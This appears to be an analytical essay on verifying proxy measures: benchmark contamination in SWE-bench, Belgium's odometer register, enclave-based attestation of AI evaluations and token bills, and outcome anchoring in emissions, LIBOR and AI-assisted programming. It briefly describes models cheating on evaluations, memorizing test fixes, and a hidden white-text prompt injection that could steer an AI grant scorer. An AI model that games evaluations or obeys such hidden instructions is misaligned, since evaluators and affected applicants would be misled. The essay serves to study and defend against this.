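The benchmark developers quoted most often for programming ability failed for reasons that had little to do with models cheating during the test. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report or feature request from an open-source project, asks it to change the code, and runs the project's own tests to check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) released a subset of these tasks that people had checked to remove broken ones, and the score became standard in product launches.

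Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to stop using the benchmark. Ganhotra summarizes OpenAI's three reasons. Some tests were too narrow and rejected correct answers over a detail that the task description didn't include, such as the name of a function. Others were too broad and checked for behaviour that wasn't part of the task. The tasks had also leaked. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

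Narrow tests and leaked solutions make each other's effects worse, even though narrow tests lower scores and leaks raise them. Suppose that 10 of 100 tasks require a function name that the task doesn't mention, and that two equally able models each solve 80 of the other 90. A model that has never seen the original fixes will fail all ten and score 80. A model that has memorized them will supply the right names and score 90. As models improve and solve nearly all the fair tasks, the unfair ones decide the ranking, and memorizing the fixes is the most reliable way to pass them.

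All of this can happen without bad faith, because the projects are public and a developer who collects code from the web will pick up the answers without looking for them. OpenAI was not neutral, since its competitors also scored well on the benchmark it was retiring. The Decoder points out that a leaked benchmark can inflate rivals' scores, particularly those of open-source models, which gives OpenAI a possible strategic motive. That motive does not weaken the evidence that models, including OpenAI's own, had memorized fixes.

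OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew that advice too within five months. It reported in its later audit that the pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Five software engineers reviewed each task that the audit had flagged, and about 30% of the whole set turned out to be broken. That leaves roughly 512 sound tasks, but a score of 80.3% means 587 passes, so the best model must have passed at least about 75 of the broken tasks.

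### An audit trail for leaderboards

Ganhotra's proposal is that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would accompany the score and contain:

- how people reviewed the benchmark by hand, what they found and which tasks they removed;
- the unstated requirements that the tests take for granted, such as names and interfaces;
- what the publisher did to prevent and check for leaks, and how much uncertainty remains;
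- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, wherever one part is cleaner than the rest.

The same would apply to companies' internal benchmarks. Companies already disclose some of this information. OpenAI noted evidence of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro when it launched GPT-5.5, and Anthropic included a similar note when it launched Claude Opus 4.7, but both companies kept the affected scores as headline figures.

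The second score would probably be the most useful. Suppose that half of a benchmark's tasks date from before the models' training and half from after. Model A scores 94% on the old tasks and 66% on the new, for a total of 80%. Model B scores 78% on the old tasks and 74% on the new, for a total of 76%. A buyer who sees only the totals would pick A, but one with new problems to solve should probably pick B. The new tasks may simply be harder, so a drop does not prove that the old tasks leaked into the training data. But harder tasks should lower both models' scores, and A's falls by 28 points while B's falls by only 4. The second score is noisier than the total because it uses half as many tasks.

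The trail would do less about cheating during the test. A developer could document every task faithfully and still count a pass in which the model looked up the answer. To address this, Kouremetis and colleagues propose publishing the rate of clean passes next to the raw pass rate. They found that four developers in their study report cybersecurity evaluations, but none of the four mentions in its documentation that it checked those results for cheating. Such checks are feasible, since Anthropic had excluded cheated runs from its programming scores for Claude Opus 4.7, but it had not done the same for cybersecurity.

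An audit trail also depends on the publisher releasing the details. OpenAI announced what share of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken but did not say which ones, so anyone who wants a model's score on the remaining tasks has to repeat the audit.

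## Attestation: signed evidence of how a measurement was made

*Attestation* is signed evidence of how a measurement was made, from a source that the measured party does not control. It differs from a leaderboard's audit trail, which the publisher writes. Belgium has run a simple version for used cars since 2006, in which garages and inspectors provide the evidence.

### A register of mileage readings

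A car's odometer reading is a proxy for its wear, and a seller who rolls it back can ask a higher price. *Odometer tampering* (Pastori and Vergnani, 2017), a study for the European Parliament, reports that before 2006 Belgian inspectors recorded more than 60,000 cases a year in which an odometer showed less than it had at the previous year's inspection. The count left out imported cars and cars under four years old, which did not need an annual inspection.

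A 2000 law banned odometer tampering and required every car to carry a maintenance booklet, in which garages wrote the mileage by hand. It achieved little because many older cars had no booklet, or one that began only in 2000, and sellers controlled the booklets.

Under a 2004 law, sellers no longer control the record of a car's mileage. Garages, tyre shops and inspection stations must report the mileage of the cars they handle to Car-Pass, a non-profit register. A seller must give the buyer a certificate listing the dated readings, and a buyer who doesn't get one can cancel the sale and claim a full refund. Suppose the register has 90,000 km for a car in 2022 and 130,000 km in 2024. If the owner rolls the odometer back to 80,000 km before selling, it won't match the certificate. To prevent that, the owner would have had to roll it back before every garage visit, starting years earlier. Even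 this would probably fail for newer cars that transmit their own mileage. Car-Pass's *Annual Report* for 2025 counts 1.61 million of them, about a fifth of the cars in use.

The share of Belgian-registered cars with a rolled-back odometer fell from 8.6% in 2006 to about 0.2% in 2008, according to Car-Pass data that Pastori and Vergnani cite. In 2025 it was 0.12%, or 923 cars, compared with about 64,000 at the 2006 rate. The 2006 figure is uncertain because Car-Pass printed its first certificate on 1 December that year, so it had at most one month of certificates to count. But the old inspection records suggest fraud on a similar scale, and Car-Pass (2025) estimates that sellers had rolled back the odometers of at least 10% of used cars at that time.

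Belgium also ran publicity campaigns, and its courts imposed stiff penalties, so the register may explain only part of the decline in odometer fraud there. The Dutch experience suggests that registers do reduce fraud considerably. In the Netherlands, garages began to report mileage voluntarily in 1991, when sellers were rolling back the odometers of an estimated 13–14% of cars. The rate was still 8–9% when reporting became compulsory in 2014, and it dropped to around 1% within about three years. The same law made tampering an offence, so the effect of compulsory reporting is hard to isolate. Yet when the Dutch authorities started sharing their readings with Slovakia in 2016, an estimated 37% of the cars that Slovakia had imported from the Netherlands turned out to have manipulated odometers. Exported cars may be older and more tempting to alter, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.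 Fraud seems to have persisted where buyers could not look up the old readings.

Belgium's own imports have the same weakness. Car-Pass found false readings on 0.50% of cars imported in 2025, four times the domestic rate, even though it had no usable foreign readings for up to half of them. For those cars, the first entry in the register comes from the import inspection, and Car-Pass warns buyers that some fraudsters roll the odometer back just before it, which puts a false reading on the certificate. The Brussels Times' *Belgium keeps 8th spot in Europe's used car market transparency index* reports that carVertical, which sells vehicle histories, found rolled-back odometers on 2.1% of the cars it checked in Belgium. The rate for the whole market is likely between that figure and Car-Pass's 0.12%, because carVertical's customers probably look up cars they have doubts about, while Car-Pass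 can count only the fraud it detects.

Sharing readings across borders would close much of this gap. In April 2025, the European Commission proposed that every member state keep such a register and exchange its data. *Europe agrees to adopt Belgian Car-Pass system to combat odometer fraud* (newmobility.news, 2025) reported a political agreement that December. Car-Pass expected the final text during 2026.

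Since January 2026 the Belgian certificate can also show the condition of an electric car's battery, but the seller decides whether to upload a test report. Sellers with worn batteries presumably won't upload one. Car-Pass wants a law requiring manufacturers to report battery condition four times a year, which would take the choice away from the seller.

### How a processor can act as the witness

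In 2025, 14,597 companies sent readings to Car-Pass, and probably few of them had a stake in any particular sale. An AI company's servers have no comparable group of outside observers. *Remote attestation* instead uses the processor as the outside source. It requires a trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, which is a part of the processor isolated by hardware from the rest of the machine. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's administrator should not be able to read or change what is running there.

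Suppose a company wants to prove that it ran a public program *f* on an input *x*, together with some private data *s*, and got the result *r*. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, and Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describe essentially the same procedure:

1. The company loads f into the enclave. Before f starts, the chip computes its *hash*, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single character of the program produces a completely different hash, and finding another program with the same hash should be practically impossible.
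2. The program runs and produces r. It then asks the chip for a report that contains the fingerprint of f, a hash of x and r together, and a random number that the verifier has just sent.
3. The chip signs the report with a private key that never leaves the hardware. The key derives from a secret that the manufacturer put into the chip at the factory, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
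4. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate, compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program, and makes sure that the random number is the one it sent. A company that tries to pass off an old report fails this last check.

In symbols,

report = Sign(Hash(f), Hash(x, r), random number)

The private data s does not appear in the report. An AI company can therefore put its model there and keep it secret.

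Jin and colleagues tried the procedure on a guardrail, a program that screens an AI agent's answers for harmful or false content. In 210 trials, they altered the guardrail's code, a byte of the signed report, or the answer shown to the user, and the altered result failed verification every time. The enclave slowed screening and answering by 25% to 38%, while the verifier's check took about 5 milliseconds. Renting a machine with enough memory for the enclave cost $0.19 an hour, 18.5 times the price of the small machine that would be enough without it. These trials show that the software computes correctly, but they included no attacks on the hardware.

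A fingerprint is useful only if the verifier knows which program it belongs to. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) recommends software that always compiles to the same file, so that anyone can build it from the published source and get the same fingerprint. One honest person who gets a different fingerprint can then expose a swapped program. Somebody still has to read the source for flaws such as an enclave that accepts remote logins, which could let an administrator change the program after the chip had taken its fingerprint.

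A valid report therefore proves that the approved program started in a genuine enclave and gave the result r for the input x. This proof holds only if the manufacturer has kept its keys secret, the isolation works, and the approved program has no vulnerability that would let someone alter it. The verifier cannot inspect the chip's lowest layers of software, so it must trust the manufacturer about them. According to Trask and colleagues, cheating would require the manufacturer and the machine's operator to collude. Assuming that they don't is usually safer than assuming that the measured party is honest, as long as the measured party is not also the operator.

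### A signed receipt for tokens

Token bills are an obvious use for attestation, because a provider that reports its own counts can gain by inflating them. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that inflated counts could pass three recently proposed auditing methods, which all rely on evidence from the provider. The strongest remedy the paper discusses is a small metering program that runs in an enclave, counts the tokens and signs a receipt tying the count to the customer's request.

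For the four-token answer "Tangier, Morocco", the receipt would contain the meter's fingerprint, a hash of the question and answer, and the token count. The customer can hash the text on her own screen and check that it matches the receipt. If the meter only counted a list of tokens supplied by the provider, the provider could pad the list to seven and still get a signed receipt. The meter must therefore split the text itself by a fixed rule, or take the tokens directly from a model running in the same enclave. A fixed rule always gives the same count for the same text, so the provider cannot inflate it. A customer who had the rule could count the tokens herself, so for visible text the enclave is mostly useful when the provider wants to keep its tokenizer secret.

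Hidden reasoning is harder to verify because the customer has no text to compare with the hash. Even if the meter counts correctly, its signature does not show that the model produced the text it counted. If a bill covers 200 visible tokens and 1,800 hidden ones, the customer can use the receipt to verify only the visible ones, a tenth of the tokens billed.

To settle the rest, the enclave must also run the model. The fingerprint then covers the model and the software that operates it, and the meter counts tokens as the model generates them. The receipt shows that this model, given this question, generated 2,000 tokens. Hoque and colleagues discuss this arrangement but did not build it, and they list its overhead at scale as an open problem. The arrangement also would not stop a provider from letting its model write needlessly long answers, because the model does generate those tokens and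 the receipt for them is valid.

### Attestable Audits

The same method can certify a benchmark score. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme for an auditor and an AI company that do not trust each other. The auditor wants to keep its test questions out of training data, and the company does not want to hand over its *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model.

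Each side first checks the enclave's signed report, then encrypts its own material so that only the enclave can open it. Inside, the auditor's program runs the test and outputs a single overall result. The chip signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and the statement goes into a public log. When a customer later sends the company a question, the model that answers also runs in an enclave. This enclave starts only if the model's hash matches the one in the log, and the customer gets a signed statement with the answer. This prevents a company from submitting a careful model for the audit and selling a different one.

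The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Amazon's enclaves. These did not support graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run language models, so the model had to run in compressed form on ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarizing and toxic conversation.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | General knowledge score |
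|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, ordinary processor, compressed model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, ordinary processor, compressed model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, full model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave made the test about 2.2 times as expensive. By the prices in the table, the attested test cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. The paper's summary gives a figure of 21.7 times, which is the ratio between the two set-ups without an enclave. At 1.84 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes nearly three minutes. Most of the expense comes from not using a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that a production version on GPUs with enclave support could reduce the overhead to about five times.

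Compression creates a proxy gap because the scheme lets a company audit a compressed copy of a model and offer customers the full version, with a signed statement that the copy was made from the full model. Schnabl and colleagues treat the copy's result as a valid approximation, but in their own test the two versions scored more than seven points apart on general knowledge. A company could have a reason to prefer the copy's score if it were better.

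### The double-blind evaluation of August 2026

The prototype used a model that anyone can download, so it had no secret weights to protect. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which both sides had secrets to protect (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Its main partner was AVERI, a non-profit institute that evaluates AI systems. The software came from OpenMined, another non-profit, which had tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the 2024 trial used only the old public model GPT-2 and part of a public set of biology questions.

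An outside evaluator normally has to send its questions to the company's servers, where the company could read them. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce the risk that the questions will end up in training data, but outsiders can't check whether the company honors them. The alternative is for the company to give the evaluator its model's weights. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a company has done this with the unprotected weights of a leading model just to keep a benchmark secret.

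In the pilot, AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers, and had its own staff judge them.

| | Google DeepMind could see it | AVERI could see it |
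|---|---|---|
| Model weights | yes | no |
| Test prompts | no | yes |
| The model's answers | no | yes |
| Google's code for running the model | yes | only in part |

Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test of the same model on the same terms, with its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Trask and colleagues, whose report comes jointly from the organisations involved, publish no scores from either test. The pilot is therefore evidence that the procedure can work between real organisations, but not of how safe the model is.

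The last row of the table shows the weak point. Code that runs in the enclave can read the prompts, so AVERI needed to know that Google's code would not copy them out. Under the design, the model's owner may black out parts of its code if software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere. But Google's code used proprietary functions that were not on any public list, and replacing them would have been too much work for a pilot. Google told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same fingerprint, because each build includes a private signing key.

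Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud. The usual argument for enclaves is that the machine's operator and the chip's maker are unlikely to collude against the user, but here Google was both the operator and the party being measured. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that using Google's services increases the trust placed in Google, and they plan to revisit the matter. None of this suggests that Google looked at the prompts, but AVERI's assurance rested partly on Google's good faith, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. A rerun on another company's cloud, with AVERI checking the attestation, would be much more convincing.

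Computing overhead seems to be a smaller obstacle than it was for Schnabl and colleagues. The pilot used an Nvidia H100, a GPU with enclave support, and Trask and colleagues put the overhead below 5%, citing a 2023 article on Nvidia's technical blog. They found that the hard part was getting organisations to agree on contracts and review each other's code. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is small enough to fit on one GPU. The largest models need many GPUs, and linking enclaves across them is still a planned next step.

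The pilot also lacked the last stage of Attestable Audits. Trask and colleagues describe no signed link between the model in the enclave and the one that serves the public, so Google's customers have to take the company's word that the two are the same.

### Proofs of computation and re-execution

A *cryptographic proof of computation* would remove the need for a trusted chip. Running a language model amounts to a long series of additions and multiplications, and a proof can show that they were done correctly. The provider commits to its weights by publishing a hash of them once. With each answer, it supplies a proof that those weights produce that answer from the customer's question. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, the customer can check it without repeating the computation or learning anything about the weights. The proof could also cover hidden reasoning, because text added as padding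 would not follow from the committed weights.

The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. Schnabl and colleagues describe one such system as "orders of magnitude slower" than their own, which was about a hundred times slower than a GPU. Bicakci wrote in April 2026 that proofs had worked for selected neural networks but still required a prohibitive amount of computation for language models with tens of billions of weights. Proofs are not yet an option for a provider that answers millions of questions a day.

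*Re-execution* is much simpler. A third party gets the model and the question, runs the computation again and compares the results. Each check takes roughly as much computing as the original answer, so checking everything would about double the computing bill. Because models usually pick their words partly at random, the provider also has to record the random numbers it used. Even then, small differences in arithmetic between chips can change an occasional word. The bigger obstacle is confidentiality, since the third party needs the customers' questions and the model's weights, which companies are unlikely to share for a billing check if they already refuse to share them for a benchmark.

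| Method | Extra computing cost | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | from under 5% to many times, depending on the hardware | the chip's maker, its isolation, and whoever verifies the report |
| Proof of computation | prohibitive for large language models | the mathematics behind the proof and the software that checks it |
| Re-execution | about the cost of the original, for each case checked | the third party's honesty and its ability to keep secrets |

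For large models, attestation is the only one of the three methods that is affordable to use on every answer and lets the weights stay secret, which is probably why most of the practical work has gone into it. Re-execution makes sense when the third party already has the model, as with open weights, or when a regulator can demand access to it.

### When the signature is valid and the number is wrong

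Hardware protections sometimes fail. Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks on enclaves, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from outward signs such as timing, and attacks that make the processor misidentify where in memory it has stored something. The signed report covers the chip's internal software, so once a flaw is known, verifiers can refuse to accept chips that have not installed the fix. This protects later measurements but doesn't restore confidence in earlier ones, because a receipt from before the discovery is still correctly signed and the verifier can't tell whether someone had already used the flaw.

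Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers. This makes a result harder to forge, but it also makes the weights and questions easier to steal, because each maker's enclave holds them. Suppose each of three makers' enclaves has a 5% chance of being broken, independently of the others. A forger would have to break all three, and the chance of that is 1 in 8,000. But the chance that at least one enclave leaks the weights and questions is about 14%.

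Even a perfect enclave can process a false input. Bicakci proposes attestation for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency would sign a record linking the original proposal, the scoring guide, the model and the score. A rejected applicant could then have an independent body confirm that nobody had tampered with the process. But an applicant can hide instructions to the model in a document, such as white text on a white background. If the model follows them, the record will correctly show that the approved model applied the approved guide to the proposal and gave it a high score. Bicakci adds a cleaning step that removes invisible text and logs anything suspicious, but concedes that the problem remains open. Similarly, the imported car with an early rollback has a genuine certificate but a false first entry.

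Attestation is also hard to combine with secrecy. Users can check a fingerprint against the source only if the source is public, but a public program is easier to game. Jin and colleagues warn that a malicious developer could study an open guardrail and learn to get harmful answers past it, each with a valid proof attached. Bicakci instead hides the scoring guide from applicants, who must then rely on an auditor to compare the fingerprints for them.

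The most basic limit is that a faithfully run measurement may measure the wrong thing. One of the guardrails that Jin and colleagues tested caught only 54% of unsafe content, so proof that it ran is weak evidence of safety. They ask developers not to advertise it as more than that. A signed hospital record would expose an invented stroke, but it would also confirm a mild case of vascular disease for which Medicare overpays. Mileage has the same problem on a smaller scale, because 100,000 km of motorway driving wears out a car very differently from 100,000 km of city deliveries but gives the same reading.

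Volkswagen's diesels would have passed an attestation check. The software that recognized the emissions test stayed in the car afterwards, so its fingerprint would have been the same in the laboratory and on the road. An inspector might have found the cheating code by reading the source. Otherwise, detecting it required measuring exhaust emissions in ordinary driving.

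## Outcome anchoring: checking the proxy against what happened

Measuring a car's exhaust in ordinary driving is an example of *outcome anchoring*, which means tying a proxy to results that someone observes later or independently. If the score is false, the result will not match it. The label covers a family of practices, not one standard technique. Medical researchers ask whether an early sign of recovery predicts survival, regulators compare banks' estimates with actual trades, and lecturers re-mark a few of the essays that students have graded for one another. Most versions follow the same steps:

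1. Record the proxy and freeze it, so that nobody can revise it once the result comes in.
2. Fix in advance which result the proxy should predict, when to observe it, and how large a miss will count.
3. Observe that result through a source that the measured party does not control.
4. Measure the gap between the predicted result and the actual one.
5. Adjust the payment or rating according to the gap.

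In the effort-and-gaming model, a teacher who earned 10 for every point added 10 points by teaching and 20 by drilling question formats. Suppose the school gives the same pupils a different test a year later and takes back 10 for every point that has disappeared. All of the taught gain survives, but only a tenth of the drilled gain does. If *b* is the bonus per point, *c* the penalty per lost point and *h* the share of the drilled gain that survives, then

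reward per drilled point = b − c(1 − h) = 10 − 9 = 1

With k = 0.5, the teacher now adds only 2 points by drilling and still adds 10 by teaching.

Pupils also forget things they really learned. If a fifth of the taught gain fades within the year, the teacher loses 2 in penalties for each taught point, and she cuts her teaching from 10 points to 8. The school can avoid this by allowing for a fifth of any gain to fade and penalising only the shortfall beyond that. Her teaching then returns to 10, but her drilling rises to 6, because the allowance also covers part of the drilled gain. The school also has to know how much fading is normal, which it could learn from classes whose teachers earn no bonus.

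### Volkswagen on the road

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road tests of three diesel cars fitted with portable instruments. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a second emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both had met it in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit in most driving.

Hills, cold weather and hard acceleration all raise emissions, so some gap between laboratory and road results is normal. But the BMW stayed mostly within the limit on the same kind of journey, which made those explanations much less plausible for the Volkswagens.

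Even so, the tests did not show why the cars' emissions were so high. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators had tested the cars again and refused to approve its next models. The mismatch gave the regulators a reason to keep investigating, and their power to withhold approval forced Volkswagen to explain it.

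The European Union has required a road test for new car models since 2017, so a program that detects a laboratory test no longer helps a manufacturer much. But the road test covers set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, and a manufacturer could tune a car to run cleanly only inside those ranges. The first version also let new models emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, partly to allow for error in the portable instruments.

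### From banks' estimates to actual trades

The London Inter-Bank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was a set of interest rates meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. In 2012 it covered ten currencies and fifteen loan lengths, and contracts worth at least $300 trillion referred to it, according to HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012). Each day a panel of banks estimated what it would cost them to borrow. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest estimates and averaged the rest.

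The banks had two reasons to distort the rates they submitted. A low figure made a bank look safe, since lenders charge risky borrowers more. Many banks also held contracts that gained or lost money when LIBOR moved. In June 2012 Britain's Financial Services Authority fined Barclays £59.5 million. It found that Barclays had taken its own traders' requests into account when it submitted rates, and had lowered some submissions to avoid bad press. US authorities fined the bank a further $360 million.

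Discarding extreme answers did not prevent this. Suppose eight banks would honestly submit 3.00%, 3.01% and so on up to 3.07%, and the administrator drops the top two and the bottom two. The average of the middle four is 3.035%. If the bank at 3.05% submits 2.90% instead, the administrator discards the false figure, but 3.01% replaces 3.05% in the middle four and the average falls to 3.025%. On a $10 billion position, a hundredth of a percentage point over three months is worth $250,000.

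HM Treasury's review recommended keeping LIBOR but anchoring it to real transactions. Banks would have to support their submissions with transaction data, and the administrator would stop publishing rates for currencies and loan lengths with too few trades. But banks had largely stopped making each other the kind of loans LIBOR measured, so many of the rates had little to be checked against. By 2017 it was increasingly clear to British regulators, including the FCA (the Financial Services Authority's successor), that LIBOR lacked active underlying markets. The last LIBOR rates appeared on 30 September 2024, as the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024) announced.

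In dollar contracts, the main replacement was the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government bonds. The New York Fed's *Secured Overnight Financing Rate Data* describes it as a volume-weighted median of actual transactions, so half of the money is lent at or below the published rate, and nobody submits an estimate. Replacing the proxy with the outcome is the most thorough form of anchoring where enough outcomes exist.

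Someone could still try to move SOFR, but only by trading, which costs money, whereas the false LIBOR submission cost nothing. Suppose $1 trillion of overnight loans is spread evenly over rates from 4.25% to 4.35%, with a median of 4.30%. To pull the median down to 4.29%, a bank would have to lend another $200 billion at 4.25%, giving up about $280,000 of interest in one night. Many contracts use an average of the daily rates over a longer period. Lowering a three-month average by the same amount would cost the bank about $25 million, a hundred times what it would earn on the $10 billion position.

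Rates on real trades can also mislead. A bank that lends to its own subsidiary at an odd rate loses nothing overall, and an investor may accept a low rate on a loan to get a particular bond. In November 2024 the New York Fed removed trades between affiliated firms from the largest part of its data and began excluding the 20% of lending there with the lowest rates. Its *Statement Regarding Modifications to the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR) Methodology* (2024) presents these changes as improvements in measurement and does not allege manipulation.

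Unlike LIBOR, SOFR also reflects little of how risky banks are, because it is based on loans backed by government bonds, which carry almost no risk that the borrower's failure will cost the lender money. Users who wanted a rate that rises when banks are in trouble lost it. But SOFR is much harder to fake, partly because the New York Fed based it on something that people trade in large amounts every day.

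### Two studies of AI-assisted programming

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its several hundred engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The company measured progress by merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues or review software examine before someone merges it. An engineer could raise this count by splitting one change into two or submitting trivial ones.

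He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers there through 196,212 pull requests. The average number of pull requests per active developer per month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. As an anchor, they used the share of pull requests that were *reverts*, changes that undo an earlier change. That share declined slightly. They also looked for other signs that engineers had reached the target without doing more work.

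| If engineers had only pushed up the count | What He and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| The rise would begin soon after the order, for everyone | About 10% came with the order; most of the estimated gain followed each engineer's own use of AI |
| Pull requests would get smaller | The median size rose from 35 to 61 lines |
| The extra ones would be routine | Features grew 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for all pull requests |
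| Longer hours would account for the rise | Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain |

The timing is the most persuasive of these results, because engineers who did not use AI faced the same target. The size of the pull requests is weaker evidence, since AI makes long code as easy to produce as short code. The growth in bug fixes is ambiguous, because an engineer who introduces a fault and then repairs it makes two pull requests where a careful colleague would have made one. He et al. could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones, but they found that engineers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature.

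Reverts are a weaker anchor than they seem, because someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change. Over the same period, the share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers filled much of the gap. A steady revert rate could therefore mean that quality held steady, or that faults increased while fewer people looked for them. He and colleagues treat their checks as evidence against gaming, not as proof that the added code is valuable.

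In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further towards the user. They combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on when each adopted AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

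| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. A buyer who paid for programming by the line would have paid 17 times as much for 1.3 times as many releases. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four.

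### Why a gap does not prove gaming

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference between 180% and 30% to bottlenecks. AI speeds up writing code, but people still have to review it, combine it with other work and decide when to release it. Although the difference looks like a clear case of an inflated proxy, nothing in the study suggests that anyone paid or ranked these developers by their commits, so they had no obvious reason to inflate them.

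They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-produced work and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows how strong the effect is:

output = (½·A⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of code and H is the human work on it, both starting at 1. The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. Unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption, and the full model has several stages, but even this simplified version produces a gap as large as the observed one without any gaming.

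Other innocent explanations are possible. Teams may put more changes into each release, and a useful app may need longer than three months to find its users. The figures also leave out software that companies write for internal use. Demirer and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the new apps are poor or whether users are slow to discover them.

Looking at when and where a gap opens is more informative. Gaming should begin when the reward begins and be greatest among the people who gain most from a higher score, whereas a bottleneck should appear whether or not anyone rewards the proxy. He et al. used timing in this way when they compared the date of the order with the dates engineers adopted AI. The comparison isn't conclusive, because AI may also make gaming easier. In the effort-and-gaming model, AI can lower k, and gaming would then also start with adoption. He et al. acknowledge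 that a response to the target that began exactly at adoption is the main rival explanation, so they also looked for split pull requests.

### When the truth is expensive

The work itself produces reverts and releases at no extra cost. In other settings, each true result costs money, and the user can afford only a few. For instance, a lecturer with 300 students may have them grade one another's essays because her teaching assistant can mark only some of the essays. She could reward students whose grades agree with other students' grades, which is called *peer prediction*. Or she could have the assistant re-mark some of the essays, reward the students whose grades agree with his, and give everyone a flat reward for grading the rest.

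Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that rewarding students for agreeing on grades usually makes things worse, although it seems to make better use of the available information. Students can agree without reading anything, for example by giving high grades to long essays. A scheme that uses only the students' reports, with no prior knowledge of how careful reports are distributed, cannot distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about length, so it cannot guarantee that careful grading will earn the highest reward.

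Suppose half of the essays deserve a pass, the assistant is always right, and length has nothing to do with quality.

| | Students who read carefully | Students who grade by length |
|---|---|---|
| Match the assistant | 80% | 50% |
| Match a classmate who works the same way | 68% | 100% |

A match earns 10 points, and reading an essay costs a student effort worth 1 point. Under spot checks alone, with each essay checked with probability p, careful reading pays if 8p − 1 is at least 5p. The general condition is

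p ≥ cost of effort / (expected reward for careful work − expected reward for careless work)

which here gives 1/(8 − 5), or one essay in three. Tripling the reward for a match would reduce this to one in nine.

Now suppose the lecturer rewards agreement among students on the essays the assistant does not check. A careful class earns 8p + 6.8(1 − p) − 1 per essay, and a class that grades by length earns 5p + 10(1 − p). The careful class does better only if p is at least 0.68. The agreement bonus doubles the checking needed because it rewards students for coordinating on whatever is easiest.

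The general theorem requires that, without checks, the careless arrangement earns at least as much reward as the honest one even when reading takes no effort. Gao and colleagues show that this holds, under mild conditions, for every scheme of this type they knew of. They also assume that the assistant's marks are unbiased and that rewards cost the lecturer nothing, which is reasonable for course points but not for cash. They report that an earlier peer-grading system of theirs, which worked this way, was effective in a large class over three years.

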